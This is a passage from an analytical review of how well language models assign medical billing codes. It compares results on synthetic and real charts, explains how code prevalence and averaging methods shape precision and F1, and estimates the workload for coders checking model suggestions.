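| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
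| Real outpatient notes from several hospitals | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The headline gain of 26 points comes from the real outpatient notes with the plain prompt. The reference codes for those notes cover little beyond the main complaint, so a model that codes everything it finds does badly until it learns to code less. On the outpatient benchmark, the gain shrinks from 22 points to 5 when the prompt is already good, so much of the apparent effect of style there came from clearer instructions. On MIMIC-IV, the style instructions made no real difference. Shing and colleagues designed their scales for outpatient notes with two or three codes, and suspect that the scales don't suit hospital stays with about 14.

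Telling the model to code as inclusively as possible lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points on every source. The model and the notes were the same, so the drop shows how much a score depends on whether the model includes the same kinds of codes as the people who made the reference. A buyer comparing two products can't tell from F1 alone whether one codes better or was just tuned to the test's conventions.

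Shing and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining 23% of disagreement style rather than error. Their auditors could remove bad codes that a team had assigned, but the audit had no step for adding codes the team had missed. If a patient's quadriplegia affected the visit, leaving it out may well be a mistake, and the audit would not have recorded it. The Veradigm review could not detect omissions either. To find them, reviewers would have to code the notes from scratch before seeing anyone else's codes.

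## Whether a score on synthetic charts predicts a score on real ones

Even with perfect reference codes, scores on synthetic and real charts would differ because the notes themselves differ. Cook and colleagues never ran their model on a real chart, so it isn't known how far its F1 of 0.70 would drop there. Other models that researchers scored on both generated text and real notes did much worse on the real notes, but the size of the drop varied too much for developers to correct synthetic scores by a standard amount.

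*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a 2026 survey, sorts studies by the kind of notes used for training and for testing. Cook and colleagues used synthetic charts for both. According to the survey, the strongest evidence that synthetic data is useful comes from training on synthetic notes and testing on real ones. Most coding studies also include real notes in the training data, which makes their results harder to interpret.

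### From code descriptions to discharge summaries

In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first taught several models the ICD-10-CM code list by training them on 74,260 pairs of a code and its official description. The models gave the right code for less than 4% of the descriptions before training and 97 to 99% afterwards. The test used the same pairs as the training, so it only measured how well the models had memorized the list.

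Clinicians rarely use the official code descriptions, so Hou and colleagues added a second stage of training on generated variations of them, with reordered words, typing errors, abbreviations, two to five conditions run together, or one condition inside a sentence. The test had 10,000 phrases of each kind. Their codes were different from those in the second-stage training phrases, but the models had seen every code's description in the first stage. The table shows exact matches for the smallest model, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters.

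| Test | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered words | 36.2% | 87.5% |
| Typing errors | 58.4% | 94.2% |
| Abbreviations | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Two to five conditions together | 3.9% | 98.0% |
| One condition in a sentence | 49.5% | 97.3% |
| Real discharge summaries | 0.0% | 69.2% (first code only) |

The model that scored 69.2% had also trained on 10,000 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Hou and colleagues didn't test a model on real notes after training it on the generated phrases alone, so it's unclear how much the phrases contributed to that score. Even after training on real summaries, the model scored 18 to 29 points lower on real notes than on generated phrases.

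The real-note score is also a top-1 accuracy, so wrong or missing codes after the first one don't lower it. Hou and colleagues kept only the hospital's four highest-priority codes for each stay, while a MIMIC-IV stay has about 14. A model that returned only those four codes would have an F1 of about 0.44 against the full list.

They also report a top-4 accuracy of 64.3%, defined as the chance that the correct code is among the model's first four. By that definition it could not be lower than top-1 accuracy, but it is. The number of codes scored rises from 2,211 for top-1 to 8,590 for top-4, so the figure seems to be the share of the first four codes that were correct.

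The results table describes the test as 10,000 notes, but the top-1 row has only 2,211 codes. According to the methods section, Hou and colleagues drew 10,000 summaries that they hadn't used in training, then kept only the 2,211 from admissions mainly for heart and circulatory disease. The score therefore covers about a fifth of the sample, in a specialty that is common in this hospital's data. The model might do better or worse on the other admissions.

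Hou and colleagues also examined 535 wrong codes from 200 of the real notes:

- In 42% of cases, nothing in the note supported the code. One example was tobacco dependence in a note that never mentioned smoking.
- In 38%, the note mentioned signs of a condition but lacked the measurements needed to diagnose it.
- In 12%, the code broke a coding rule, for example by listing high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease separately instead of using the combined code I12.9.
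- In 8%, the model misread the context, as when it coded a past cervical cancer as a current one.

About 80% of the errors concerned whether a condition belonged on the chart at all. The generated phrases couldn't test that, because each one came from the description of a code that applied.

### Why invented notes can be easier to code

An older experiment, *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* (Falis, Gema and colleagues, 2024), tested the same model on synthetic and real notes. GPT-3.5 wrote 9,606 summaries from lists of code descriptions that the researchers had adapted from real MIMIC-IV patients. It had an F1 of 0.48 when coding its own summaries and 0.15 when coding real MIMIC-IV summaries, where more than 90% of the codes it assigned were wrong. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the prompt for each synthetic summary already contained the descriptions of the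 correct codes.

Four clinicians then rated ten of the synthetic summaries and ten real ones from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the rare conditions | 4.35 | 4.53 |
| Correct account of the other conditions | 4.18 | 4.38 |
| Believable patient | 4.75 | 3.15 |
| Believable hospital course | 4.78 | 2.25 |
| Acceptable for clinical use | 4.55 | 2.23 |

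The clinicians often disagreed on individual ratings, and they worked in Britain while the real notes were American, but the gaps in the last three rows are large. The clinicians also criticized GPT-3.5's writing. They said it tended to copy the wording of the code list, as in "anaemia, which was unspecified", mentioned trivial findings such as a normal body mass index, and described the complications of a patient's diabetes as if they were unrelated.

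Each of these habits matters for coding. Codes are easy to find in notes that repeat their official descriptions, and a model gets no practice with the rules for linking related conditions when the notes don't connect them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and current models write much better notes, but the Veradigm pipeline still gives a language model a list of codes and has it write a note to fit them.

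Quality checks can make a synthetic test easier too. Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, had GPT-5 write letters about epilepsy patients and then extract the seizure frequency from each one. They discarded letters where the extracted frequency didn't match the intended one. In an early trial this removed nearly 10% of the examples, mostly complicated ones. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but a test set built this way loses many of its hardest cases. Outside medicine, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that reading tests written by language models were often valid but easier for other models than tests written by people.

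Synthetic notes can also be harder to code than real ones. Liu and colleagues had small models rewrite MIMIC notes, then trained and tested the classifier PLM-ICD on each version. Its micro F1 was 0.564 on the original notes and between 0.452 and 0.522 on the rewritten ones. The study describes this as a loss of 4 to 10%, but the figures are F1 points, and the largest loss is 11. Predicting payment groups, which needs only a rough picture of the patient, worked about as well on the rewritten notes as on the originals. Rewriting in short chunks raised micro F1 for coding to between 0.519 and 0.549.

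The loss was visible because the reference codes stayed the same while the notes lost detail. The Veradigm pipeline labels the finished note, so a dropped detail would make the chart simpler without lowering the score.

### Training on synthetic notes and testing on real ones

The epilepsy study is the best evidence that synthetic training can work. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on about 15,000 synthetic letters, which cost around £300 to generate. They tested the models on 300 real letters from King's College Hospital in London, with answers checked by two senior clinicians. Micro F1 reached 0.79 when the models sorted patients into ten seizure frequencies and 0.86 with four broader groups. These scores matched or beat those of models trained on 1,481 real letters. However, each letter had only one correct answer out of at most ten, while a coding model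 has to choose an unknown number of codes from more than 70,000.

Synthetic notes worked less well for the broader task of summarizing real hospital stays. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), models trained on synthetic notes did worse on every measure than models trained on the original notes.

Researchers in diagnosis coding have mostly added synthetic notes to a large set of real ones. The table shows how that changed the scores of four kinds of classifier on real MIMIC notes. The first two rows are from Falis and colleagues, the next two from Vo, Wu and Ding (2026), in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, and the last from Liu and colleagues.

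| Classifier and notes added | Micro F1, before | Micro F1, after | Macro F1, before | Macro F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAAT, 9,606 GPT-3.5 summaries | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Multi-Res CNN, same summaries | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| PLM-ICD, about 90,000 notes for rare codes | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| GKI-ICD, same notes | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| PLM-ICD, rewritten MIMIC notes | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.174 | 0.214 |

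The overall effects were small, and the GPT-3.5 summaries slightly lowered micro F1. But they helped with some of the 114 rare codes that Falis and colleagues targeted. Macro F1 on those codes rose from 0.139 to 0.177 for Multi-Res CNN and from 0.066 to 0.119 for CAML, but only from 0.145 to 0.150 for LAAT. Falis and colleagues suggest that the extra notes may have confused LAAT by making rare codes look more common than they are. Codes with no real training examples hardly benefited, and only one of them was ever predicted correctly.

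Vo and colleagues generated up to 50 notes per code, with the most for the rarest codes. Their prompts included synonyms, related codes and excerpts from real notes. They acknowledge that gains of less than one point may not justify the computing required. It's also unclear whether the synthetic notes produced the gains, because the improved models had extra training and no comparison model had the same amount on real notes. The paper's example of a code with no training data, N18.23 for stage 3 kidney disease, isn't a real ICD-10-CM code, which raises some doubt about how carefully the team checked its labels.

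Synthetic notes may help more where real ones are scarce. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to assign procedure codes. Trained on 100 real notes, it had a micro F1 of 0.048, no better than without fine-tuning. Adding synthetic notes doubled that to 0.098, still far too low to use.

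All of these studies measure whether synthetic notes are useful for training, but a hospital offered a model that scores well on synthetic charts needs to know how far the score will fall on its own.

### Charts that physicians can't tell apart

Developers sometimes address this question by showing that their charts look real. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built records for 1,268 invented patients from practice questions for medical licensing exams. Ten physicians each tried to tell five of these records from five real ones. They were right 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. With 100 judgments, the true figure could plausibly be from 43% to 63%.

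The real records came from MIMIC-IV, and Park and colleagues first converted them to the format of the synthetic ones. A program reordered the sections, spelled out abbreviated lab tests, cut radiology reports down to their conclusions and removed sections that only one group had, including the assessment and plan from the real notes. It left the clinical prose unchanged. The conversion was justified, because the layout alone would otherwise have shown which records were real, but it also removed some of the mess that a coding model has to deal with. The result is decent evidence that the invented patients are medically plausible, but much weaker evidence that their charts are as hard to code as real ones.

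Park and colleagues also state that their records don't simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors. These are common in real charts and probably account for many coding mistakes. The records' mix of diseases comes from medical education, so it differs from the mix a hospital would see.

Evaluators' judgments are a weak test of whether synthetic notes are realistic. In *LusoClin* (2026), a project on synthetic notes in Portuguese, evaluators judged 67% of a small set of real notes to be synthetic.

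### How the share of affected charts changes precision

A model can have the same error rates on synthetic and real charts and still have much lower precision on the real ones. Suppose it assigns a code to 87% of the charts where the code applies, about the recall that Cook and colleagues report for frailty codes, and to 1% of the charts where it doesn't. The table shows the results for 10,000 charts if the code applies to 20% of them, as it might in a test set built around that condition, and if it applies to 1%, as it might in a clinic.

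| | Code applies to 20% of charts | Code applies to 1% of charts |
|---|---|---|
| Charts where the code applies | 2,000 | 100 |
| Of these, the model finds | 1,740 | 87 |
| Charts where it doesn't apply | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, the model wrongly codes | 80 | 99 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In the clinic, more than half of the model's assignments of this code would be wrong. The model is as accurate as before on each type of chart, but there are far more charts on which it can assign the code falsely and far fewer on which the code is correct. To keep a precision of 0.96 there, it would have to reduce its rate of false assignments from 1% to about 0.04%.

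In general:

Precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-assignment rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of charts where a code applies, is easy to raise by accident in a synthetic test, because a developer who wants to test frailty codes will generate charts that contain them. Cook and colleagues list 2,128 frailty cases in their results and describe a test set of 761 charts. If the cases are individual codes on those charts, the average chart had almost three frailty codes, far more than charts from an ordinary clinic would have.

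Synthetic charts don't inflate precision for every code. If a generator picked its starting codes evenly from the whole list, each code would still be rare in the test set. A very common code, such as the one for high blood pressure, might even appear less often than in real charts, which would make the model's precision on it look too low. The inflation is worst when the developer concentrates on a short list of conditions.

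The 1% rate of false assignments may not carry over to real charts either. A real clinic has many patients who resemble frail patients without being frail, such as an older man who tripped once on a loose rug. Its notes also mention conditions in order to rule them out, as in "no falls since last visit". A generator that starts from the conditions a patient has may produce fewer such cases, giving the model fewer chances to assign a code wrongly. This may partly explain why the Veradigm model's precision was so much lower in the expert review than on the held-out charts, though faulty labels are more likely the main cause.

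Developers could fix much of the prevalence problem by publishing each code's recall and false-assignment rate, so that a hospital could put its own prevalence into the formula. Gan and colleagues publish the mix of answers in each test set. Letters that give no usable seizure frequency make up 54% of the 300 real letters but only 27% of the 1,166 synthetic ones, so the overall scores on the two sets wouldn't be directly comparable.

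### What synthetic tests are good for

Synthetic tests can be worth running even if they don't predict real scores. Before any hospital has agreed to share data, a developer can use one to check whether the model writes valid codes in the right format. Synthetic tests also help evaluate the model on conditions that a hospital sees once a year, for which there are too few real charts to measure recall.

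Synthetic charts are probably best used for checking coding rules, because the developer decides what is true of the patient. For example, they could generate two charts that both mention high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease and differ only in whether the physician says the two are unrelated. The chart without that statement should get the combined code, and the other shouldn't. The same method works for distinguishing a past cancer from a current one, or a suspected diagnosis from a confirmed one. Park and colleagues make a related point about real records, where it can be hard to tell whether a model reasoned badly or the record was incomplete.

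Failing a test on synthetic charts is more informative than passing one. A model that misses a combination code when both conditions are clearly stated is unlikely to find it when they are ten pages apart in a real chart, but passing does not rule out failure on real charts.

It is less clear whether synthetic tests can at least rank models correctly. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models' accuracy on synthetic tests had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy on tests written by people. The correlation was only 0.28 when a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the questions, because they were too easy. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models on questions about documents, and their ranking differed substantially between the synthetic and human tests, in some cases reversing.

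None of these tests involved medical coding, but one finding about search engines seems particularly relevant. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that synthetic tests often overestimate systems based on language models, especially when a language model also supplies the labels. If the same is true of coding, a synthetic test could favor a fine-tuned language model over a classifier such as PLM-ICD, one of the comparisons buyers most need.

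### What a paired test would look like

A paired test would score one model on both kinds of chart under the same conditions. It could work like this:

1. The developer fixes the model, the prompt and the edition of the code list before the test begins.
2. Two or more hospitals or clinics that played no part in building the model provide a random sample of real charts. The developer generates synthetic charts for the same specialties and types of visit.
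3. The same coders code both sets from scratch, without seeing anyone else's codes. Two coders read each chart, and the researchers report how often they agreed before settling their differences.
4. One program scores both sets, using exact match and the same averaging method, and reports precision and recall separately.
5. The researchers adjust the synthetic results to the prevalence of each code in the real charts and see how much of the gap remains.

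Adding a second system, such as a classifier, would show whether the two at least rank in the same order on synthetic charts as on real ones. The researchers could also convert some of the real charts to the synthetic format, as Park and colleagues did. If the model then scored higher on them, part of the gap would come from layout and abbreviations rather than the patients' conditions.

Rare codes would need a separate sample. In a random set of 1,000 charts, a code that applies to 1% of charts would appear in only about ten, so one more miss would lower its recall by about 10 points. The researchers could search the hospital's records for more charts with that code, but they would then have to correct for having made it more common, as with the synthetic charts.

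The main requirement is the coders' time. Kim and Ganapathi give 24 minutes as typical for an inpatient chart. At that rate, two coders reading 500 charts each would need about 400 hours in total, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

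## How accuracy varies by clinical domain and by how common a code is

Coding models do much better on some charts and codes than on others, whether the charts are real or synthetic. A single F1 score for a whole test set averages over these differences, so a model that scores well can still fail in a particular clinic or on a particular kind of code.

### Three clinical domains on synthetic charts

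The table gives Cook and colleagues' scores on held-out synthetic charts for each of the three groups of codes they considered hard: advanced illness, frailty, and social determinants of health.

| Domain | Cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced illness | 896 | 0.901 | 0.838 | 0.863 |
| Frailty | 2,128 | 0.873 | 0.875 | 0.873 |
| Social determinants of health | 1,176 | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.767 |
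| All three | 4,200 | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.841 |

The combined F1 of 0.841 for the three domains is well above the 0.704 that the same model scored on exact diagnosis codes overall, even though these were supposed to be hard codes. One reason is that the scores are averaged differently. The 0.704 is an average of F1 scores for each chart, while the 0.841 is an average of F1 scores for each code, weighted by the code's number of cases. Common codes therefore dominate the 0.841, and models usually do best on common codes.

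This method can also hide wrong extra codes. Suppose ten charts each have one reference code, R54 for frailty. The model assigns R54 to all ten but also adds a different wrong code to each chart, and none of these codes is in any chart's reference codes. Each chart's F1 is 0.67, and so is the per-chart average. If a "case" means an appearance in the reference codes, which Cook and colleagues don't specify, the ten wrong codes have no cases and so no weight. The weighted F1 is then the F1 for R54 alone, which is 1.00. The domain precision of 0.85 may be too high for the same reason.

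The two figures also cover different codes. The 0.704 covers every diagnosis code on the charts, while the domain scores cover only three limited groups for which the team deliberately generated charts. Most other codes probably had few training examples. If the training set had about 14,500 charts, with starting codes drawn at random from more than 70,000, most codes would not have been the starting code for any chart. Cook and colleagues changed both the averaging method and the set of codes, so their results don't show whether the model codes these domains better than the rest of medicine.

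### Why social circumstances are hard to code

The F1 for social circumstances is about 10 points lower than the other two. Cook and colleagues attribute this to documentation that is often implicit, fragmented or inconsistent. A physician who diagnoses heart failure normally writes "heart failure", but a housing problem may appear only as "sleeping on his sister's couch since March". The coder then has to decide whether that is homelessness, unstable housing or neither.

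A clear statement in a chart may not justify a code. Under the official guidelines, coders should assign Z60.2 (living alone) only if living alone comes with a problem or risk that affects the patient's health. The guidelines also let coders use social information documented by nurses and social workers, whose notes a model may never receive.

Some of the gap may come from the reference codes. The pipeline's labeler had to interpret the same vague sentences, and if it did so inconsistently, no model could match it perfectly.

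The weakest categories concerned psychosocial circumstances, the physical environment and limits on what patients could do for themselves. When Cook and colleagues averaged the scores by ICD-10-CM chapter, no chapter was extremely weak. They take this as a sign that ambiguity within categories causes the errors. A breakdown by chapter is also too coarse to reveal the weak categories.

The study also compared each category's F1 with its number of training examples. Categories with many examples consistently scored high, while those with few varied widely. The study concludes that ambiguous documentation probably explains the remaining errors better than a lack of data, but the evidence for this is thin. The comparison includes only categories with at least ten test cases. Since the test set was 5% of the data, even the smallest of these would have had roughly 190 training cases, so the comparison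 leaves out rare categories almost entirely. With only ten test cases, chance alone would also produce wide variation in scores.

### Results in single specialties

Studies of single specialties report anything from very poor to nearly perfect results, partly because they set their models very different tasks.

**Hand surgery.** A study in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* in August 2026 gave 90 real charts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini. According to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), a summary on a website for coders, the chatbots got 91.5% of procedure codes right but only 23.9% of diagnosis codes. The charts covered three operations: carpal tunnel release, cubital tunnel release (for a trapped nerve at the elbow) and trigger finger release. To get the procedure code right, a chatbot mainly had to recognize which of the three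 the chart described. CPT codes for these operations also leave out the side of the body, which is billed as a separate modifier, but the diagnosis code has to include it. A missing or wrong side was the most common error. Prompts that stressed the side helped, but HCC Buddy gives the improvement only as "40%", which could mean a rise to 40% accuracy or a rise by that proportion. Either way, most of the diagnosis codes would still have been wrong. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

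**Surgical billing.** In *Practical Design and Benchmarking of Generative AI Applications*, Rollman, Rogers and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, a small open model from Microsoft, on one institution's surgical reports and the matching claims. Precision and recall were both 72% for diagnosis codes. For procedure codes, precision was 79% and recall was 77%. The gap between diagnosis and procedure codes was far smaller than in the hand-surgery study, perhaps because the model was trained on complete claims. It did worst on modifiers, with 64% precision and 63% recall. About 1% of the diagnosis codes it produced were invented.

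**Gynecologic oncology.** *Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B with AI-generated medical diagnoses* (Liang, Chen and colleagues) trained a model on generated text and tested it on 83 real discharge records. Accuracy was 6% before fine-tuning, 24% after fine-tuning on the basic ICD-10 codes, 90% with ten generated diagnosis statements added per code, and 95% with twenty. This is encouraging for synthetic training data, though with 83 records the true accuracy of the best model could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%. The study reports accuracy and kappa, which suggests that each record received one code from a fairly short list, whereas a cancer patient who also has diabetes and kidney disease needs several.

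Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, fine-tuned a language model on short psychiatric diagnosis descriptions that clinicians had typed in Spanish and experts had matched to a list of 85 codes. The model reached a micro F1 of 0.866 and a macro F1 of 0.804. Some clinicians had typed an ICD code into the description, and the researchers' software replaced it with the code's official wording, so those texts practically contained the answer.

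In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used 499,601 radiology reports from University Hospital Essen in Germany. Their model assigned codes from the GOÄ, the German fee schedule for private medical services, which describe the radiologists' work rather than the patients' diagnoses. They fine-tuned five copies of a 4-billion-parameter model and kept a code only if at least three copies chose it.

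| Specialty | Study | Test text | Codes scored | Fine-tuned? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand surgery | Summary by HCC Buddy | 90 real charts | CPT; ICD-10-CM | No | 91.5% correct; 23.9% correct |
| Surgical billing | Rollman and colleagues | Real surgical reports | ICD-10-CM; CPT; modifiers | Yes, on real reports | Recall 72%; 77%; 63% |
| Gynecologic oncology | Liang and colleagues | 83 real discharge records | ICD-10 | Yes, on generated statements | 95% correct |
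| Psychiatry | Ortega and colleagues | Real short descriptions | 85 ICD codes | Yes, on real descriptions | Micro F1 0.866 |
| Radiology | Arzideh and colleagues | Real reports | GOÄ fee codes | Yes, on real reports | Micro F1 0.886 (all reports); 0.703 (selected reports) |

These scores are not interchangeable. The surgical and radiology models were trained and tested on data from the same institutions, so they would probably score lower at others. The two highest diagnosis scores, in psychiatry and gynecologic oncology, seem to come from tasks with few possible codes.

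### How routine cases raise an average

A model can do badly in psychiatry too if it has to read the whole record. Malycha and colleagues broke down the results of CODEXA, the South Australian coding model, by hospital unit:

| Episodes | F1 |
|---|---|
| Dialysis units | 99.4–99.7% |
| Focused specialties such as neurology | 78.7–86.9% |
| Psychiatric care and patients with many complex conditions | 24–47% |
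| All episodes | 71.0% |
| All episodes except dialysis | 57.9% |

CODEXA reads hospital records and assigns Australian diagnosis and procedure codes. Including dialysis visits raises its overall score by 13 points, but the hospital network already codes those visits automatically, so CODEXA's accuracy on them doesn't help coders.

About 32,000 of the 50,000 test episodes were not dialysis visits, so dialysis made up roughly 36%. Weighting the two groups by their size gives a rough check:

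0.36 × 99.5% + 0.64 × 57.9% ≈ 73%

That is close to the reported 71%. By the same arithmetic, the model would score about 79% in a hospital where half the episodes were dialysis and 58% in one with none, although it would code any given episode equally well in both. Malycha and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the lower figure and for comparing it, rather than the 71%, with results on MIMIC.

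In the German radiology study, the routine reports contained only a fixed template for a normal finding. The model's micro F1 was 88.6% on all 50,126 held-out reports, but 70.3% on 500 reports that Arzideh and colleagues drew from those containing more than a template. The share of reports with every code correct fell from 86% to 36%.

The higher F1 score estimates the model's performance across the department's whole workload, and the lower one estimates its performance on reports that need careful reading. Arzideh and colleagues chose the micro average because common procedures create most of the clerical work, which is reasonable if the aim is to save time. They acknowledge that rare codes can matter financially.

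The choice of reports also changed which model scored higher. On the 500 reports, the fine-tuned model scored 70%, while GPT-5, with the code definitions and two examples in its prompt, scored 58%. Arzideh and colleagues then removed 150 reports whose codes depended mostly on the hospital's own surcharge rules, along with surcharge codes that had no basis in the text. On the remaining 350, GPT-5 scored 89.5% and the fine-tuned model 74.2%. The fine-tuned model apparently led at first because it had learned the hospital's billing habits. A hospital that wants to reproduce those habits should prefer the fine-tuned model, while one that wants a model to understand reports might choose GPT-5.

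On the 500 reports, the fine-tuned model had a higher F1 than the open model Kimi K2 (70% against 49%), but Kimi K2 got every code right on more reports (44% against 36%). A coder who has to open every report with an error might save more time with Kimi K2.

### Tests limited to frequent codes

Developers can also raise a score by leaving out the harder codes. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 coding studies, though it does not claim to be a systematic review. Eight of the studies reported results only for the 50 most frequent codes, and three only for other short lists. Four more also reported results for the full list but based their argument on the top-50 results.

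In MIMIC-III, the 50 most frequent codes account for 34% of all the codes assigned. About 94% of hospital stays have at least one of them, but even a perfect model limited to those 50 codes could not fully code any stay. With the 800 most frequent codes, it could fully code only about 20% of stays.

Gan, Rybinski and colleagues also argue that a short list can mislead researchers about which model is best. In one study, a plain neural network beat a newer design called CAML on the top 50 codes but lost to it on the full list. They say model rankings on the two lists have a "low correlation", but their own example doesn't really support that. The rank correlation for the six models they list is 0.77, and PLM-ICD comes first on both lists. A top-50 test seems good enough to identify a clearly better model but unreliable for comparing models that are close.

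They criticize a popular metric, AUC-ROC, for similar reasons. AUC-ROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct code above a randomly chosen wrong one. On a list of 26,000 codes, even a value of 0.99 means that, on average, about 260 wrong codes score higher than a correct one. PLM-ICD's AUC-ROC, averaged over codes, was above 95% on all three versions of MIMIC they examined. Its mean average precision, which drops when wrong codes rank near the top, was below 70%.

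The strictest measure is the share of stays with every code right. None of the six models exceeded 1.1%. Human coders got every code right in 54% of episodes in a small British study, though MIMIC's intensive-care and emergency patients are probably harder to code than that study's.

The "full" code list for the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV contains less than 19% of the possible diagnosis and procedure codes, so testing on it can't measure a model's accuracy on the rest.

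### Codes with few training examples

Most of the codes that do appear in MIMIC-IV appear only a few times. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, August 2026) presents a classifier designed for such codes and breaks down its results by the number of training examples. The table compares its micro F1 within each group of codes with that of PLM-CA, a close relative of PLM-ICD.

| Training examples per code | Number of codes | PLM-CA | CoLa-ICD |
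|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.659 |
| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.426 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.359 |
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.204 |

About three-quarters of the codes are in the bottom row, where PLM-CA is almost always wrong. Yet its micro F1 over all codes is 0.570, compared with 0.600 for CoLa-ICD, so the two systems look nearly equal if you see only the overall scores.

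CoLa-ICD supplements the training charts by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write abbreviations and everyday phrases that a clinician might use for each code, such as "former smoker" for a history of tobacco use. The system also learns which codes tend to appear together and is trained to distinguish each code from similar wrong ones. The extra phrases and synonyms helped most. Removing them lowered F1 on the rarest codes from 0.204 to 0.155.

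An F1 of 0.20 is still too low to rely on, and the macro F1 over all codes was only 0.108. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman also warn that scores on rare codes depend heavily on how charts are split between the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned language model also had a low macro F1, so the weakness isn't limited to classifiers. Looking codes up can help, but the lookup workflow that did best on rare codes in Yock and colleagues' tests got almost no injury codes right.

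Models can also do poorly on rare codes when the code list is short. Of the 85 psychiatric codes in Ortega and colleagues' study, 29 made up 80% of all assignments, and the model never correctly predicted four of the others. Three of those had ten samples or fewer, but the fourth, F32.3 (severe depressive episode with psychotic symptoms), had 55. Fine-tuning the language model, instead of training a separate classifier on its unchanged output, raised micro F1 only from 0.862 to 0.866 but raised macro F1, which weights every code equally, from 0.757 to 0.804.

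### Breakdowns that a report should give

A hospital needs more than one average to judge whether a model suits its own charts. A useful report would include:

- **Precision and recall by code frequency.** The report should say how many codes are in each group and how many valid codes the test never covered.
- **Scores by type of visit or hospital unit**, with each unit's share of the test charts. Routine visits that existing software already codes need their own line.
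- **Separate scores for diagnosis codes, procedure codes and modifiers**, since a model can do well on one and badly on another.
- **Scores for codes with special difficulties**, such as those that depend on the side of the body, injuries and social circumstances. Whole chapters are too broad for this.
- **The codes that the model never gets right**, by name, so that coders know to look for them.
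- **The share of charts with every code right, and the share with the right main diagnosis.**

Results for small groups also need a margin of error. If a model finds a code on five of the ten charts where it applies, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Yock and colleagues deliberately tested more charts with rare codes, which reduces this uncertainty, but an average over such a sample no longer reflects the mix of charts in a real hospital.

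If a report published the number of charts, codes assigned, reference codes and correct codes for each group, a hospital could scale each group to match its own patients and work out the precision and recall to expect. In the South Australian case, a hospital with no dialysis unit would leave out the dialysis episodes.

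## What happens when working coders use the suggestions

When a model lists too many codes, developers often say that a coder will remove the extra ones, as Cook and colleagues do for the Veradigm model. This assumes that checking a list takes less work than writing one, and that coders notice the wrong codes. Randomized trials in Taiwan and Scandinavia have measured coding time, but the evidence on what people notice comes mostly from other jobs.

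### The work of checking one chart

In the expert review of the Veradigm charts, the model had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.86. For a chart with five reference codes, that gives:

Right suggestions = 5 × 0.86 = 4.3

All suggestions = 4.3 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 13.4

Wrong suggestions = 13.4 − 4.3 ≈ 9.1

The coder would look at about 13 codes and reject nine of them. The model also misses 0.7 codes per chart on average, so the coder still has to read the chart to find them.

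Whether this saves time depends on how quickly a coder can reject a wrong code. Certified coders in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record, according to Dai and colleagues. Rejecting nine wrong suggestions would take under five minutes at 30 seconds each, but 18 minutes at two minutes each, which is most of the time manual coding takes. A coder can quickly reject a code if the line the Veradigm model cites for it doesn't mention the condition. Rejecting a frailty code may take longer, because the evidence can be anywhere in the chart.

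Some wrong codes will also get past the coder. Suppose that a coder keeps every right suggestion, adds nothing, and overlooks a certain share of the wrong ones. The precision of the finished list is then:

Final precision = precision ÷ (precision + (1 − precision) × share overlooked)

| Share of wrong suggestions overlooked | Final precision, starting from 0.32 | Final precision, starting from 0.78 |
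|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.92 |

With the Veradigm figures, a coder who catches nine out of ten wrong suggestions still produces a list on which about one code in six is wrong. High recall with low precision is therefore good enough only if coders check the suggestions very carefully. The second starting figure, 0.78, is the precision of BioMistral, the best model in the Taiwanese trial.

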